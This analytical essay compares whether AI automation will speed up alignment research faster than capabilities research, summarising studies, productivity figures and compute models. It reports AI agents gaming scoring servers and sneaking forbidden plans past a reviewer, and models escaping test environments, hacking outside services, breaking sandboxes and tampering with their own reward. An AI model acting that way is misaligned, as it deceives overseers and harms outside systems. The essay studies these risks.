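Building more environments for alignment research may not be enough for it to catch up, because an agent practising on alignment tasks also learns to write training code, choose data and work out why an experiment failed, all of which are useful in capabilities research. The overlap is clearest in environments modelled on PostTrainBench, where a developer could switch from rewarding an agent for making a model more honest to rewarding it for making the model better at mathematics by changing only the benchmark.

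The more ambitious environments have the same problem. An agent that learns to predict the results of alignment experiments may also get better at choosing which capabilities experiments to run, and one that can continue an alignment project from half-finished notes can probably do the same in other fields. Hobbhahn's proposal for training monitors would also produce a more skilful attacker, because it trains them against a second model that keeps getting better at achieving harmless versions of harmful outcomes.

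Practice environments with planted flaws probably help alignment research more than capabilities research, because the agent practises finding faults that ordinary benchmark scores don't reveal. Capabilities researchers need this skill less, though they also want to know when a benchmark is misleading. An alignment team could keep its environments private to stop other developers from training capabilities researchers on them, but then alignment researchers elsewhere couldn't use them either.

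## What automated researchers have achieved in each field

AI agents have outperformed human researchers on some problems in both alignment and capabilities research. Nearly all of these problems were scored automatically. For alignment, the main evidence comes from two Anthropic studies published in April and August 2026. For capabilities, much of it comes from AI companies' measurements of their own work, which outsiders can't easily check.

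### Learning from a weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a problem in weak-to-strong generalisation. The agents had to train a strong model to judge which of two chat answers was better, using only a weaker model's sometimes mistaken labels. Both models were small, so each training run took less than two hours.

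The agents tried to raise the performance gap recovered, where 0 means that the strong model only matches its teacher and 1 means that it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers had already reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning four published methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. If the teacher scored 60% and the strong model could reach 80% by learning from correct answers, 0.23 would correspond to a score of 64.6% and 0.97 to 79.4%.

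For example, one agent developed a method that scored 0.78. The agent first asked the strong model, before any training, which answer in each pair was better, using several wordings and both orders. It then estimated how the teacher's error rate varied with the teacher's confidence and with the strong model's judgments. It used these estimates to calculate the probability that each of the teacher's labels was right, trained the strong model on those probabilities, and repeated the calculation using the trained model's judgments. A human researcher could easily have thought of this method, and Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' methods simple and intuitive.

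The contest was unequal. The two researchers spent about 112 hours tuning existing methods, assuming eight-hour days. The agents could also get as many scores as they liked from the scoring server. Some trained models from many random starting points, kept whichever scored best and used it to train the next ones. Some changed their answer to a single test question and worked out the correct answer from whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was as low as about ten for hundreds of hours of work.

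Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified entries that cheated, such as one that ignored the teacher on mathematics problems and always chose the most common answer. But even an agent that doesn't cheat will get an inflated result if it tries hundreds of ideas on the same test and reports the best. Tests on new data are therefore more informative than the score of 0.97. In those tests, the agents' best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The code score was still about twice the best result from a method people had tuned. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse at checking code.

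Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training systems. The model improved by 0.5 points, which could easily have been chance. According to Wen and colleagues, this was the method that had scored 0.78, not the agents' best, although Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both call it the most effective. The trial therefore leaves open whether the best method would work in a production model. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to get useful opinions out of Sonnet 4 because they only asked it to pick A or B without reasoning first. They also found that the agents' methods tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were developed on.

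### Ten alignment failures

In the August study, Chen and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 a broader set of problems. Five agents worked in parallel on each of ten alignment failures for up to 48 hours, and each method they tried got about half an hour of training on one chip. The rules banned training data from stronger models, so the agents couldn't simply have the small model imitate a better-behaved one.

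Chen and colleagues used a score designed to stop an agent from improving results on one benchmark and neglecting the others. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. A model that improves from 40% to 85%, for instance, has closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 0.75 of the gap. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions by multiplying all n fractions and taking the nth root.

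Suppose a method closes 0.8 of the gap on two benchmarks and 0.1 on a third. The ordinary average is 0.57, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, which is 0.4. Raising the weakest result from 0.1 to 0.2 would lift the geometric mean to 0.50, while raising one of the others from 0.8 to 0.9 would lift it only to 0.42. If the method closed none of the gap on the third benchmark, its overall score would be zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

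The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Their leading methods improved all ten results on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The models also usually behaved better when tested with Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. This is stronger evidence than the April study produced, though most of the models were still small.

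Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to propose a method, which the team then implemented. The researchers worked on seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human method, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

But the researchers never saw any results and couldn't improve their proposals, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The best of 150 noisy scores also tends to be too high. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance gave their scores a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the top one would look about 5 points better than it was.

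The choice of human result affects the comparison even more. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the methods of six researchers closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, which one person produced without any feedback.

The two studies also seem to differ on how much human direction agents need. In the April study, giving each agent a different, vague starting point helped a lot. Without this, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under 0.7 of the gap, which was still almost three times as much as the human researchers had recovered. In the August study, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from specific human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents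 different human ideas didn't help either.

One explanation is that a vague hint stops agents from all trying the same thing, while a specific idea adds little to what they can find in published papers. The agents in August relied heavily on such papers. For flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, a variation on a published technique. They succeeded mostly by refining familiar ideas, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they could find a new one when those fail.

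A monitor caught some of the August agents cheating too, in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, the agent copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

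### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to the plan in which each AI system helps align its successor. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 had to address all ten failures together and could only create training data, not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

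Sonnet 5's solution used only about 2,400 training examples, mostly built from simple templates and public datasets. But Sonnet 5 optimised for the same kind of audit that Chen and colleagues used to compare the two models, while Anthropic's own training had to prepare Opus 4.8 for everything customers might ask of it. Sonnet 5's solution was tuned to ten failures and may do less well on others. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

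Sonnet 5 was also only slightly weaker than the model it was aligning, scoring 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index compared with 158 for the early Opus 4.8. The trial is encouraging for a plan in which each system aligns a slightly more capable successor, but it is much weaker evidence about a large jump in capability.

Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each one took half an hour to train and the tests were quick. More serious failures may only appear when a model works by itself for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them. If five agents test 150 methods at half an hour each, the training takes 15 hours, but if each method needs a three-day trial, the same search takes 90 days. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict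 which methods will work, so that agents run long trials only for the most promising ones.

### Making training code faster

The clearest capabilities result comes from a test similar to the alignment experiments. Anthropic asks each model it releases to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

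This doesn't mean that Claude could make Anthropic's real training runs 52 times faster, because those are much larger and more complicated, and engineers have already spent years speeding them up. The human figure is for a single day's work, and a researcher with a month might do much better. Still, the improvement within one year is very large, and the task is a small version of something capabilities researchers do.

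Other groups have found agents doing well on problems of this kind. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a project by the company Prime Intellect in which agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model and beat the human baseline.

Anthropic has also tried to measure the judgement that goes into research. It looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, decided whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

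Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor decision, so a score above 50% doesn't mean the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, although with 129 cases each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points. Choosing a better next step is also much easier than choosing what to study. Anthropic says Claude remains far behind people at setting goals in engineering and research.

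### How much faster the companies move

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its own research and development is automated. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index rates tasks from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By August 2026, 26% of the work had reached this level, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% had reached at least AL3, where AI does large chunks of the work under close direction, but Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

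The index measures who does the work, not how fast it progresses. It covers safety work as well as capabilities research, because Anthropic counts safety work as part of its research and development.

Anthropic's estimates of its productivity gains vary widely by measure. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company considers this almost certainly an overstatement of the real gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they could produce about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In August, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it didn't yet believe AI had doubled the pace (Benzinga, 2026).

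These estimates may be consistent. If AI makes people 4 times faster at work that used to take 60% of their time, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/4), or about 1.8. Some of the extra output is also work that nobody would have done without AI. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic is very unlikely to have given someone that job for four years, so counting the fixes as four years of progress would be misleading.

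Anthropic has become less confident that AI has sped up its research by less than a factor of two, because its most concrete tests no longer register further improvements in its models. Surveys aren't a good substitute. The evaluation organisation METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to them in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

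Outsiders know even less about OpenAI, which relied on its own measurements when it announced its intern-level system. In July 2026 it also advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the release's 81-page technical document doesn't mention this contribution. Neither company has shown that AI has at least doubled the pace of its research for a sustained period.

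### Research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could answer questions that have no automatic score. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote each paper to grade the result as they would a conference submission. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to a conference, where acceptance depends partly on luck. If a mediocre paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance to announce.

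Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two research questions. One, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has shifted away from what that model can handle. The agents had six days for each question and $3,000 to spend on using Opus 4.8, as well as chips for their experiments.

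The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven researchers who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the papers were poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

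The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' early ones, then abandoned them after small and unconvincing tests. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent ruled out six approaches in its first fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

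Both agents could ask AI reviewers for feedback, and the reviewers found many of the same faults as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, but never started over with a different approach. Each left more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent, so more money probably wouldn't have helped.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train agents, which could make up for the lack of automatic scores in both fields. However, the experiment doesn't show that the reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been just as accurate.

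A second test made it less likely that the software around the model had caused the failure. Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own coding tool. It found a better dataset than Opus 4.8 had, but used its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and also failed to make a new contribution.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. A later model might do much better, and the researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

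### Comparing the two fields

The results vary more with the kind of scoring than with the field. The bottom row of the table includes general machine-learning research because detecting a shift in data isn't clearly capabilities research. It may make a model more reliable without making it more capable.

| | Automatic score | Judgement by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Agents beat the human results on weak-to-strong generalisation and on all seven alignment failures that people worked on | The authors rejected the agent's persona paper (2 out of 6) |
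| Capabilities and general machine learning | Claude sped up training code far more than a person could in a day | The authors rejected the agent's paper on shifts in data (1 out of 6) |

Claude Opus 4.8 appears in both cells of the alignment row. It beat experienced researchers' proposals within hours when given benchmarks to improve, but produced a paper that experts rejected when it had to decide what would count as a good answer. The tasks differed in other ways too, but the model's overall ability at alignment research does not easily explain the difference in results.

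We can't tell from these results which field is ahead, because there is no common unit for comparing 97% of a performance gap with code that runs 52 times faster. The human results are also weak standards for comparison in both fields. People had one day to work on the training code, could propose a method only once in the August study, and tuned existing methods in the April study. A field could appear further ahead simply because its human researchers had less time.

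Anthropic's computing records allow a rare comparison between safety work and other research within one company. Raj reports that during a week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part that AI drove. If AI-driven work used a quarter of the total, then half of the computing power for safety went to AI-driven work, compared with about 23% for other research. This could mean that Anthropic has automated more of its safety work than of its other research. But the difference could also come from a few enormous training runs run by people, which would increase the computing power for other research without involving much human work.

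There seems to be no published experiment that gives one AI system matched tasks from both fields. Researchers could run one with the method that Kirgis and colleagues used. They could take ten unpublished alignment papers and ten unpublished capabilities papers that required about the same amount of time, and give the same agent the same budget for each paper's question. Alignment researchers might grade more harshly than capabilities researchers, or disagree more among themselves, so each group should also grade some human-written papers from its own field without knowing which ones an AI wrote.

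## How much each field is held back by compute or by labour

An AI system that was equally good at alignment and capabilities research could still speed them up by very different amounts. An automated researcher mainly adds labour. It can write code, read papers and criticise ideas, but it can't finish a three-month training run in a week. Extra labour helps most in a field that already has enough compute (computing power) for the experiments its researchers want to run. If that describes alignment better than capabilities research, the same help would speed up alignment more. This is probably the strongest argument that alignment would speed up first.

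### Which work waits for chips

Research on pre-training depends heavily on compute. A change to the training algorithm that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers have to repeat promising experiments at larger and larger scales. A thousand automated researchers could propose thousands of changes in a day, but an AI company would have enough chips to test only a few of them near full size.

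Other capabilities work needs far less compute. Developers can improve agent software, the programs that give a model tools, memory and instructions, without training the model at all. They can also look for ways to train small language models faster, as contributors do in a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made this training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold speedup took about 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work. METR considers its estimate very uncertain, and AI agents had contributed little to the contest by then. But an AI that was good at this work could do a lot of it without waiting for a large training run.

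These gains may run out quickly, though. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs calculations on a chip, which can become at most twice as efficient if it already uses half of the chip's capacity. Progress also stalls if AI improves only one part of a process, as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI progress to come in spurts. They also expect AI to help more with making models cheaper to run than with finding better model designs, which are more expensive to test.

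In alignment, theory needs the least compute. Someone trying to define deception mathematically, for example, mostly needs time to think. Many experiments also need little compute. When Chen and colleagues had AI agents work on ten alignment failures, training the roughly 150 methods for each failure took about 75 hours on one chip. In larger experiments, 12 agents spent a week on a model with 32 billion parameters and another 12 spent a week on one with 72 billion.

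Some alignment questions, such as whether a model can tell that researchers are testing it, require the most capable models available. But researchers can usually study an existing model or train it a little further, which takes much less compute than training a new one. A capabilities researcher who wants to know whether a new design works at full scale may have to do a full training run.

Overall, alignment research probably depends less on compute than capabilities research does, but the need for compute varies widely within each field. AI could speed up capabilities work on agent software before it speeds up alignment research that needs long tests of frontier models.

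### A formula for labour and compute

Economists use a production function to describe how much output people can get from given inputs. A common one is

Y = (aL^r + (1 − a)K^r)^(1/r)

Y is the pace of research, L is the amount of research labour and K is the compute available for experiments. We set all three to 1 today, so Y = 2 means research goes twice as fast as today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much the field depends on labour. At today's levels, 1% more labour makes research about a% faster.

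The last symbol, r, determines how easily labour can replace compute. It can't be higher than 1, and lower values mean replacement is harder. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution instead, σ = 1/(1 − r). If σ is 0, extra labour is useless without extra compute.

Suppose AI increases labour 100-fold in both fields while compute stays fixed, and r = −1. Research speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5), or about 2.0, in a field where a is 0.5, and by 1 / (0.9/100 + 0.1), or about 9.2, in a field where a is 0.9. This calculation has the same form as Amdahl's law, with a in place of p and L in place of s. As r approaches 0, the formula approaches L^a × K^(1 − a), and the speed-ups approach 10-fold and 63-fold.

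| How easily labour replaces compute | Speed-up if a = 0.5 | Speed-up if a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| With difficulty (r = −1, σ = 0.5) | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| More easily (r = 0, σ = 1) | 10 | 63 |
| Very easily (r = 0.61, σ = 2.58) | 35 | 85 |

If capabilities research has a weight of 0.5 and alignment has 0.9, alignment gains more in every row except the top one, and its advantage is greatest in the middle of the table. When labour can't replace compute at all, neither field speeds up, and when labour replaces compute very easily, the shortage of chips hardly matters to either.

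If σ is below 1, the speed-up has a ceiling that even unlimited labour can't exceed. For r = −1, that ceiling is 2× in the field where a is 0.5 and 10× in the field where a is 0.9. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

These weights are only illustrations, but we can estimate the real ones from spending. If a company divides its budget between staff and compute as well as it can, labour's share of the cost should equal a. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a is one third, a 100-fold increase in labour would make capabilities research 1.5 times as fast if r is −1, or 4.6 times as fast if r is close to 0. There seems to be no similar estimate for alignment. A theory group might spend almost its entire budget on salaries, while a team that trains and audits large models might spend most of its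 money on chips.

Compute won't stay fixed for long, either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. If both fields had 3.3 times as much compute and 100 times as much labour, the speed-ups for r = −1 would rise from 2.0 to 6.4 for capabilities research and from 9.2 to 25 for alignment research. The extra compute would help capabilities research proportionally slightly more, but alignment research would still have a much larger speed-up.

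### How easily labour replaces compute in practice

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If compute and labour can easily replace each other, the companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee.

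One estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) at 2.58. Each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6% more compute per employee. This suggests that labour and compute replace each other easily, so automated researchers could keep speeding up research on a fixed stock of chips.

Experiments can get more expensive even as compute gets cheaper, if they keep getting bigger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second method, which counted how many experiments a company could afford to run at close to the size of the largest models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as we'd expect if researchers can't do without these experiments. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ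 is near 0, extra labour would be nearly useless without more compute.

The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need compute in general or experiments near the frontier. The data are also poor, with only 27 observations, one per company per year, and staff figures that don't separate researchers from everyone else. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went on experiments rather than final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both values of σ could be wrong.

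The high value is also less secure than it looks. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, and a value below 1 would imply a ceiling on the speed-up. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but whether the value is slightly above or slightly below 1 matters a lot when labour becomes almost unlimited.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with Cunningham and other economists, calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. Its rough calculation suggests that AI progress can't yet keep accelerating without more people or chips. But Whitfill and Cunningham call this calculation "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

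All of these estimates are for AI research as a whole or for capabilities research, so we can't use them to work out how much further ahead alignment would be. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly give teams different amounts of labour and compute, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers and the same compute. A company could ask its alignment and capabilities managers separately. If r is −1, managers in a field where a is 0.5 should say they would progress about 1.3 times as fast, and those in a field where a is 0.9 should say about 1.8 times.

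### Getting more from the same chips

Better researchers may need fewer experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues list several ways around a shortage of compute, including predicting large-scale results from small experiments, running experiments with less compute and finding improvements that don't need experiments. If researchers could reliably learn from a model a thousandth of the usual size, they could run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu point out that learning from smaller models wouldn't change their conclusions if AI were no better at it than people. But if AI kept getting better at it, compute would limit capabilities research less, and alignment's advantage would shrink.

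There is some evidence that AI labour can replace some experimental compute. *TasteVal* (2026) tests AI systems' judgement about experiments by measuring how much they achieve with a given amount of compute. Claude Opus 5 did better when it had more time to reason. In the most demanding of four settings, it had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. However, the extra thinking also uses chips.

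Good experiment design may not be enough if the best algorithms only work in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others, who found that improvements to pre-training raised efficiency about 1.5-fold a year in small models but 2.5-fold at frontier scale. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 raises C from 50 to 100, but improving A further doesn't raise C unless T also increases.

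If AI progress works like this, even perfect automated capabilities researchers would soon have to wait for more chips, and alignment researchers could use that time to catch up. But Cunningham and colleagues mention another possible explanation, which is that researchers looked for algorithms that suit large models because companies kept building larger ones. If compute stopped growing, they might look for different algorithms and find plenty.

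### Automated researchers run on chips too

The automated researchers behind the 100-fold increase in labour run on chips that the company could otherwise use for experiments or customers. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. That share must have been 1% or less at the start, since it can't exceed 100% now. Cunningham and colleagues think companies probably still spend much less on running AI for research than on staff or experiments.

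Moving chips from experiments to agents could slow capabilities research. If r is −1 and a company used half of its experimental compute to run the extra agents, research in the field where a is 0.5 would go no faster than before, despite having 100 times as much labour. Research in the field where a is 0.9 would still go 4.8 times faster. A company short of chips would therefore get more from assigning agents to work that needs few experiments, which includes much of alignment.

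But alignment's speedup depends on how many agents work on it. Suppose capabilities research receives 100 times as much labour and alignment only 10 times as much. If r is −1, alignment still speeds up more, by 5.3 times compared with 2.0 times for capabilities. If r is close to 0, capabilities research speeds up by 10 times and alignment by only 7.9, because alignment's lower need for experiments no longer makes up for its smaller share of the agents.

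A company can also run more agents on the same chips by making its models more efficient. Tadepalli compares this to growth in the population of automated researchers, and finds that this growth is more likely than AI's range of skills to limit a self-sustaining acceleration. In his central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times more efficient, just above the factor of 2 needed to keep progress accelerating. His model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it may be too optimistic about capabilities research in particular.

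Efficiency work would give alignment many more automated researchers, but it is itself capabilities research. Much of it doesn't need large training runs, so it may be among the first capabilities work to speed up.

### Alignment experiments may become more expensive

If more serious alignment failures appear only in runs that last for days, as Chen and colleagues warn, alignment researchers will need many more chips and the value of a for alignment will fall. If it fell from 0.9 to 0.6, with r at −1, a 100-fold increase in labour would speed up alignment research by only 2.5 times instead of 9.2. That is only slightly more than the 2.0 times in the capabilities example.

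The cost of alignment experiments could also keep rising as models grow, since tests on last year's model may reveal little about this year's. Alignment would then have the same problem that Whitfill and Wu found in AI research generally using their second method, where each important experiment costs more even though chips get cheaper. Alignment researchers could still work on theory and test small models, so AI might speed up the field a lot at first and much less once the remaining questions needed expensive experiments.

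### Work that more researchers can't hurry

The production function assumes that extra researchers always find something useful to do. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this isn't realistic. If two teams make the same discovery, the second adds almost nothing. Researchers also have to divide up the work, learn from each other's results and combine them, and some steps can't start until others have finished.

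Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything an existing copy knows and share code and results immediately. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain. But copies of the same model tend to share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together.

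In capabilities research, much of the work that has to be done in sequence is computation. Each step of a training run uses the results of the previous one, so more chips allow more experiments at once but can't shorten each experiment indefinitely. In alignment research, the main example of sequential work is theory. Researchers may not know which question to ask until they have answered an earlier one, and they may have to work with a flawed concept for years before anyone sees how to replace it.

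Suppose one such line of theory would take people twenty years. Ten thousand automated researchers who thought at human speed would still need twenty years. If they thought 50 times faster, they could finish in about five months, so for this kind of work the speed of AI matters more than the number of copies. However, if two of the twenty years were spent on unavoidable waits for experiments or for people to check the results, the work would still take about two years and four months. If capabilities researchers needed only four consecutive three-month training runs to build a dangerous system, they could finish more than a year earlier, even though alignment had sped up more.

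## What AI companies have reason to automate first

An AI company can influence which kind of research speeds up first by deciding how many of its automated researchers work on alignment and how many on capabilities. It can also influence which kind AI learns to do first by choosing which practice environments to build.

### Why companies favour capabilities research

A company can often make money from a capabilities result within months. If it spends $10 billion a year on running its models, and its automated researchers find a way to cut that cost by 10%, it saves $1 billion a year. If they instead found a way to tell whether a future model was only pretending to be honest, the company might have nothing new to sell.

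Capabilities research also produces better and cheaper automated researchers. Alignment teams benefit from these too, so even a manager who cared equally about both fields might invest in capabilities first.

Competition makes caution less attractive. Suppose five companies are equally likely to cause a disaster, and one of them spends enough on alignment to halve the risk from its own models. The total risk falls by only a tenth, but that company pays the whole cost and may release its next model later than its rivals. It could reduce the total risk further by publishing its methods, but then its rivals would get them for free.

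For these reasons, some critics doubt that companies will ever use most of their AI labour for alignment. They point out that companies already employ human researchers who could work on alignment, but most of these researchers work on capabilities instead. A company that now says it can't risk falling behind could say the same when it has human-level AI and its closest rival is a few months behind.

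Alignment research can speed up a great deal without receiving most of the research labour. If a company always assigns 5% of its research labour to alignment, and AI multiplies the total by 100, alignment gets 100 times as much labour too. It might then speed up more than capabilities research, because it probably depends less on compute. Companies' incentives would make alignment research fall behind mainly if they let its share of labour fall as AI labour became more valuable, or if they trained AI for capabilities research and left it bad at alignment research.

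### Alignment work that customers want

Companies need some alignment research to sell their products. Customers object to models that fake test results, and they would object even more to an agent that broke into another company's computers to find an answer. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, along with four unnamed services. An incident like this can frighten customers and attract regulators.

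OpenAI later presented better behaviour as part of its case for releasing Astra, its next major model. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests that gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra tried in none. OpenAI had based the test on the Hugging Face incident, so the result mainly shows that the company could reduce a failure it already knew about.

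Fixing such failures may also prevent worse ones. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes training a model on 80 of its real reinforcement learning environments where models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox (an isolated test environment), attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved nearly as badly. A company that repairs these environments to make its coding assistant more honest may therefore also make it less likely to attack other computers. Anthropic warns, though, that cheating in training isn't the only cause of misalignment.

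Cheating also slows capabilities research, so the company would want to make these repairs anyway. After an experiment in which AI researchers reduced ten alignment failures in mostly small models, Anthropic said it planned to study automated alignment training on models like those it sells. So companies have commercial reasons to automate some alignment research early, especially where they can measure the failure and customers dislike it.

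### Failures that no customer has seen

Companies have less commercial reason to study failures that only future systems could produce. A model that would try to escape human control if it were more capable may still be an excellent product. Research into what its successors would do, or into whether test results from weak models apply to much stronger ones, won't attract many customers in the short term.

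Rapid progress reduces this problem somewhat. If a company releases a new model every few months, a failure that researchers expect in the next model will soon affect a product, so the company has a reason to prepare for it.

Companies don't always detect misalignment before they release a model. In tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside evaluator's test environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic later said its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviours, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve within the rules. Anthropic was able to add these tests only because it could recover from the incident.

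AI companies' incentives aren't only commercial. Executives and their families would suffer in a disaster too, and many AI researchers care about preventing one. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for the ability to slow frontier development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Companies also have to retain employees who care about this. Fortune (2024) reported a string of departures from OpenAI's safety staff after the leaders of its Superalignment team resigned. It is easier to judge how much these motives matter by looking at how companies have used their chips and staff.

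### OpenAI's 20% pledge

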